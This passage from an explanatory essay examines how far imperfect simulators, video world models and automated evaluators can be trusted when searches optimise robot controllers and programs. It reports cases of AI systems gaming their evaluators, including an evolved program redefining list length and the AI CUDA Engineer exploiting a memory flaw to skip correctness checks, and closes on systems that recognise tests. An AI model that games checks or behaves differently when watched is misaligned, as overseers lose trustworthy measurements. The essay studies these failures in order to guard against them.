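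*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about comparing controllers. It reports a correlation of 0.88 between real and simulated success rates across 18 controllers, each tested in 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones. For a controller that succeeds half the time, a success rate measured over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so some of the remaining disagreement is noise in the real measurements.

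Their video model learned from 30 hours of a robot playing with objects, largely unsupervised. Models trained on human demonstrations did worse, most often because they predicted success when the real robot failed. Demonstrations mostly show people succeeding, so these models had seen few missed grasps or dropped objects. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, recommend comparing the simulated and real movements as well as the success rates, which would expose a simulator that predicts the right number of failures for the wrong reasons.

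### When simulated trials add nothing

An imperfect simulator can still save real trials if a few of them measure its bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this to an ordinary physics simulator with a method they call SureSim. They run *n* tests both on the robot, with scores *Y*ᵢ, and in simulation, with scores *f*ᵢ. They add *N* tests in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate of the controller's real average score is

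$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The second term corrects the simulator's average error, so the estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is. Whether it is also more precise than the *n* real tests alone depends on the correlation ρ between paired scores. With unlimited simulated tests, only the variance of the correction remains:

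$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}$$

The real tests alone have a variance of σ_Y²/*n*. Simulation therefore helps only if

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}$$

If the simulated and real scores vary equally, this version needs a correlation above 0.5. Below that, a million simulated tests make the estimate worse. Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments, in which a robot arm picked up various objects:

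| Controller | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows use the same controller and simulator and differ only in that the last row leaves out a starting position that was difficult both in simulation and in reality. Most of the agreement had come from that position, and the simulator couldn't predict the smaller differences between the other three. A correlation measured on one set of tests therefore may not hold for another.

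### Optimising inside a video model

A search also concentrates on candidates with high simulated scores, among which simulated and real scores are less closely correlated. Suppose that the two scores are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.88 across all controllers. Among the tenth with the highest simulated scores, the correlation is only 0.61, and among the top hundredth it is 0.50. This drop occurs even if no controller exploits errors in the simulator. Predicting real scores becomes harder still when an optimiser produces new controllers, whose movements may be unlike any in the original comparison.

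The most harmful errors in a video model are those that show a failed action as a success. If the video shows an object rising after the gripper missed it, the controller gets a reward for missing. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning inside their video model to improve controllers that had imitated no more than ten demonstrations. Real success rates rose by up to 65%. When the video model was based on human demonstrations, training helped less and became unstable, and real success fell as the controller began to exploit failures that the model showed as successes.

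The detailed results from Yin and colleagues complicate the third premise of the argument for matching, that solutions that rely on a simulator's errors fail on the hardware. In several runs, some of the movements the controller learned earned a high reward in simulation but made no sense in reality. Many of these controllers still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suspect that the controllers had also learned useful movements, and that the situations that triggered the nonsensical ones never occurred in reality. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a controller that performs well can still contain an unused exploit, which a change in conditions might trigger.

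They also found that longer training could raise the simulated success rate while lowering the real one. They advise stopping training when results in real trials stop improving. With 20 trials per controller version, though, a small decline would be hard to notice.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the damage by changing how training uses the video model. The model predicts each stretch of video from its own earlier predictions, so errors accumulate. If each stretch has a 2% chance of going badly wrong, 18% of videos with ten stretches go wrong, compared with 64% of those with 50. Their method therefore starts some simulated runs shortly before a critical moment, such as a grasp that the current controller often gets wrong. Partway through training, it also records the improved controller and uses the recordings to update the video model.

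They tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, which stood in for reality. Every method received 2,500 recorded runs for each group of ten tasks. The average success rates over four groups were:

| Training | After one demonstration per task | After the full set of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning directly on the tasks | 44.6% | 89.7% |
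| Reinforcement learning in an earlier video model | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

Training in either imperfect simulator beat using the same number of runs on the target itself, because a video model can turn 2,500 recordings into many more practice runs. This supports using simulators that don't match the target exactly. On the group with the longest tasks, the earlier video model left the weaker starting controller at 13.8%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. WoVR also uses a different, more accurate video model, so the table doesn't show how much the changes to training contributed. Jiang and colleagues also report gains on real robots.

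*HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate model meant to detect false predictions so they do less harm during training. A long search may still find mistakes that the detector misses.

### Programs that language models evolve

In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and returns a score. Language models replace random mutation. They propose changes to the code based on earlier candidates and their scores, and the system keeps promising results for use in later proposals.

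How closely an evaluator must match real conditions depends on the problem. For some mathematical problems, the evaluator can check the answer exactly, so there is no reality gap. For assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve used a simulator based on past workloads. Google DeepMind reported that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulated gain, a recovery of about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. But one success chosen for publication doesn't show how often other transfers failed.

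*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who work with AlphaEvolve, reports that reward hacking is a frequent failure. One evolved program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. If an evaluator limits the length of a solution but relies on the list's own length value, such a program can pass with a solution of any size. AlphaEvolve now has a critique agent, a language model that looks for common loopholes before the search begins. It catches many of them, but the study found that new ones still commonly emerged during the search.

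Running programs on the real processor doesn't stop a system from exploiting flaws in the evaluation code. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, short programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia graphics processors. Sakana at first reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. After outside users tested them, the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct results.

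In a simple exploit of this kind, the evaluation program computes the correct answer, frees the memory that held it and then runs the candidate. A candidate that receives the same memory and does nothing will appear to return the correct answer almost instantly. The processor and the measured time are real, but the evaluation program is at fault, as the equipment was when it favoured Thompson's useless circuits. Running the candidate first, or overwriting the memory, would prevent this exploit. Sakana made its evaluation stricter and later in 2025 published a new benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

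Language models also write programs that control robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly trustworthy evidence about what the programs do. In one system it describes, evolutionary search raised the success rate on a simulated benchmark by ten percentage points. But researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on a robot, and often another AI model judges whether the program passed. The best of 13 such judges tested on one benchmark had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it labels correctly.

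A search can turn that error rate into a serious problem. Suppose the judge is right about 77% of working programs and 77% of failures, and one program in ten works. About 73% of the programs it passes will then be failures. If a system keeps revising a useless program and each attempt gets an independent verdict, the program has a 93% chance of passing within ten attempts.

The analogy with evolution holds well in all these cases, because the argument requires only a search and an imperfect score. Language models may find exploits that evolution would miss. Random mutation would almost never find an exploit that needs three changes, none of which helps alone, but a language model can write all three at once. But a language model can also read a description of what the user wants, so it may propose fewer accidental exploits. Nobody seems to have compared the two effects directly.

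### Systems that may recognise a test

Amodei and colleagues suggest planting weaknesses, or trip wires, in a system's environment and watching whether the system exploits them, which a well-behaved one would not do. They warn that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere. Ofria's organisms stopped replicating when they received the test inputs, which shows that a system can behave differently under test without understanding anything. But they evolved that response over many generations in which the test determined which organisms survived.

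Even without any such selection, a language model might behave differently in a test it has never encountered, because it may have learned from its training data what tests usually look like. The calculations about winners and their errors describe what a search selects, so they don't predict how often this happens. Evidence about evolved robots can't establish that either.

The ability to recognise tests would also change what matching has to achieve. A simulator for a walking robot can leave out the legs if the controller doesn't need them, and varying its parameters hides many of its errors. But if a system can recognise a test, any difference from ordinary use might reveal the test, even one that doesn't affect the score, such as implausible names or a computer with no other users. Random variation wouldn't help if every version still looked like a test. To find out whether a particular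 system behaves differently when tested, researchers would have to give it the same task in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, and compare its behaviour in both with records of its ordinary use.
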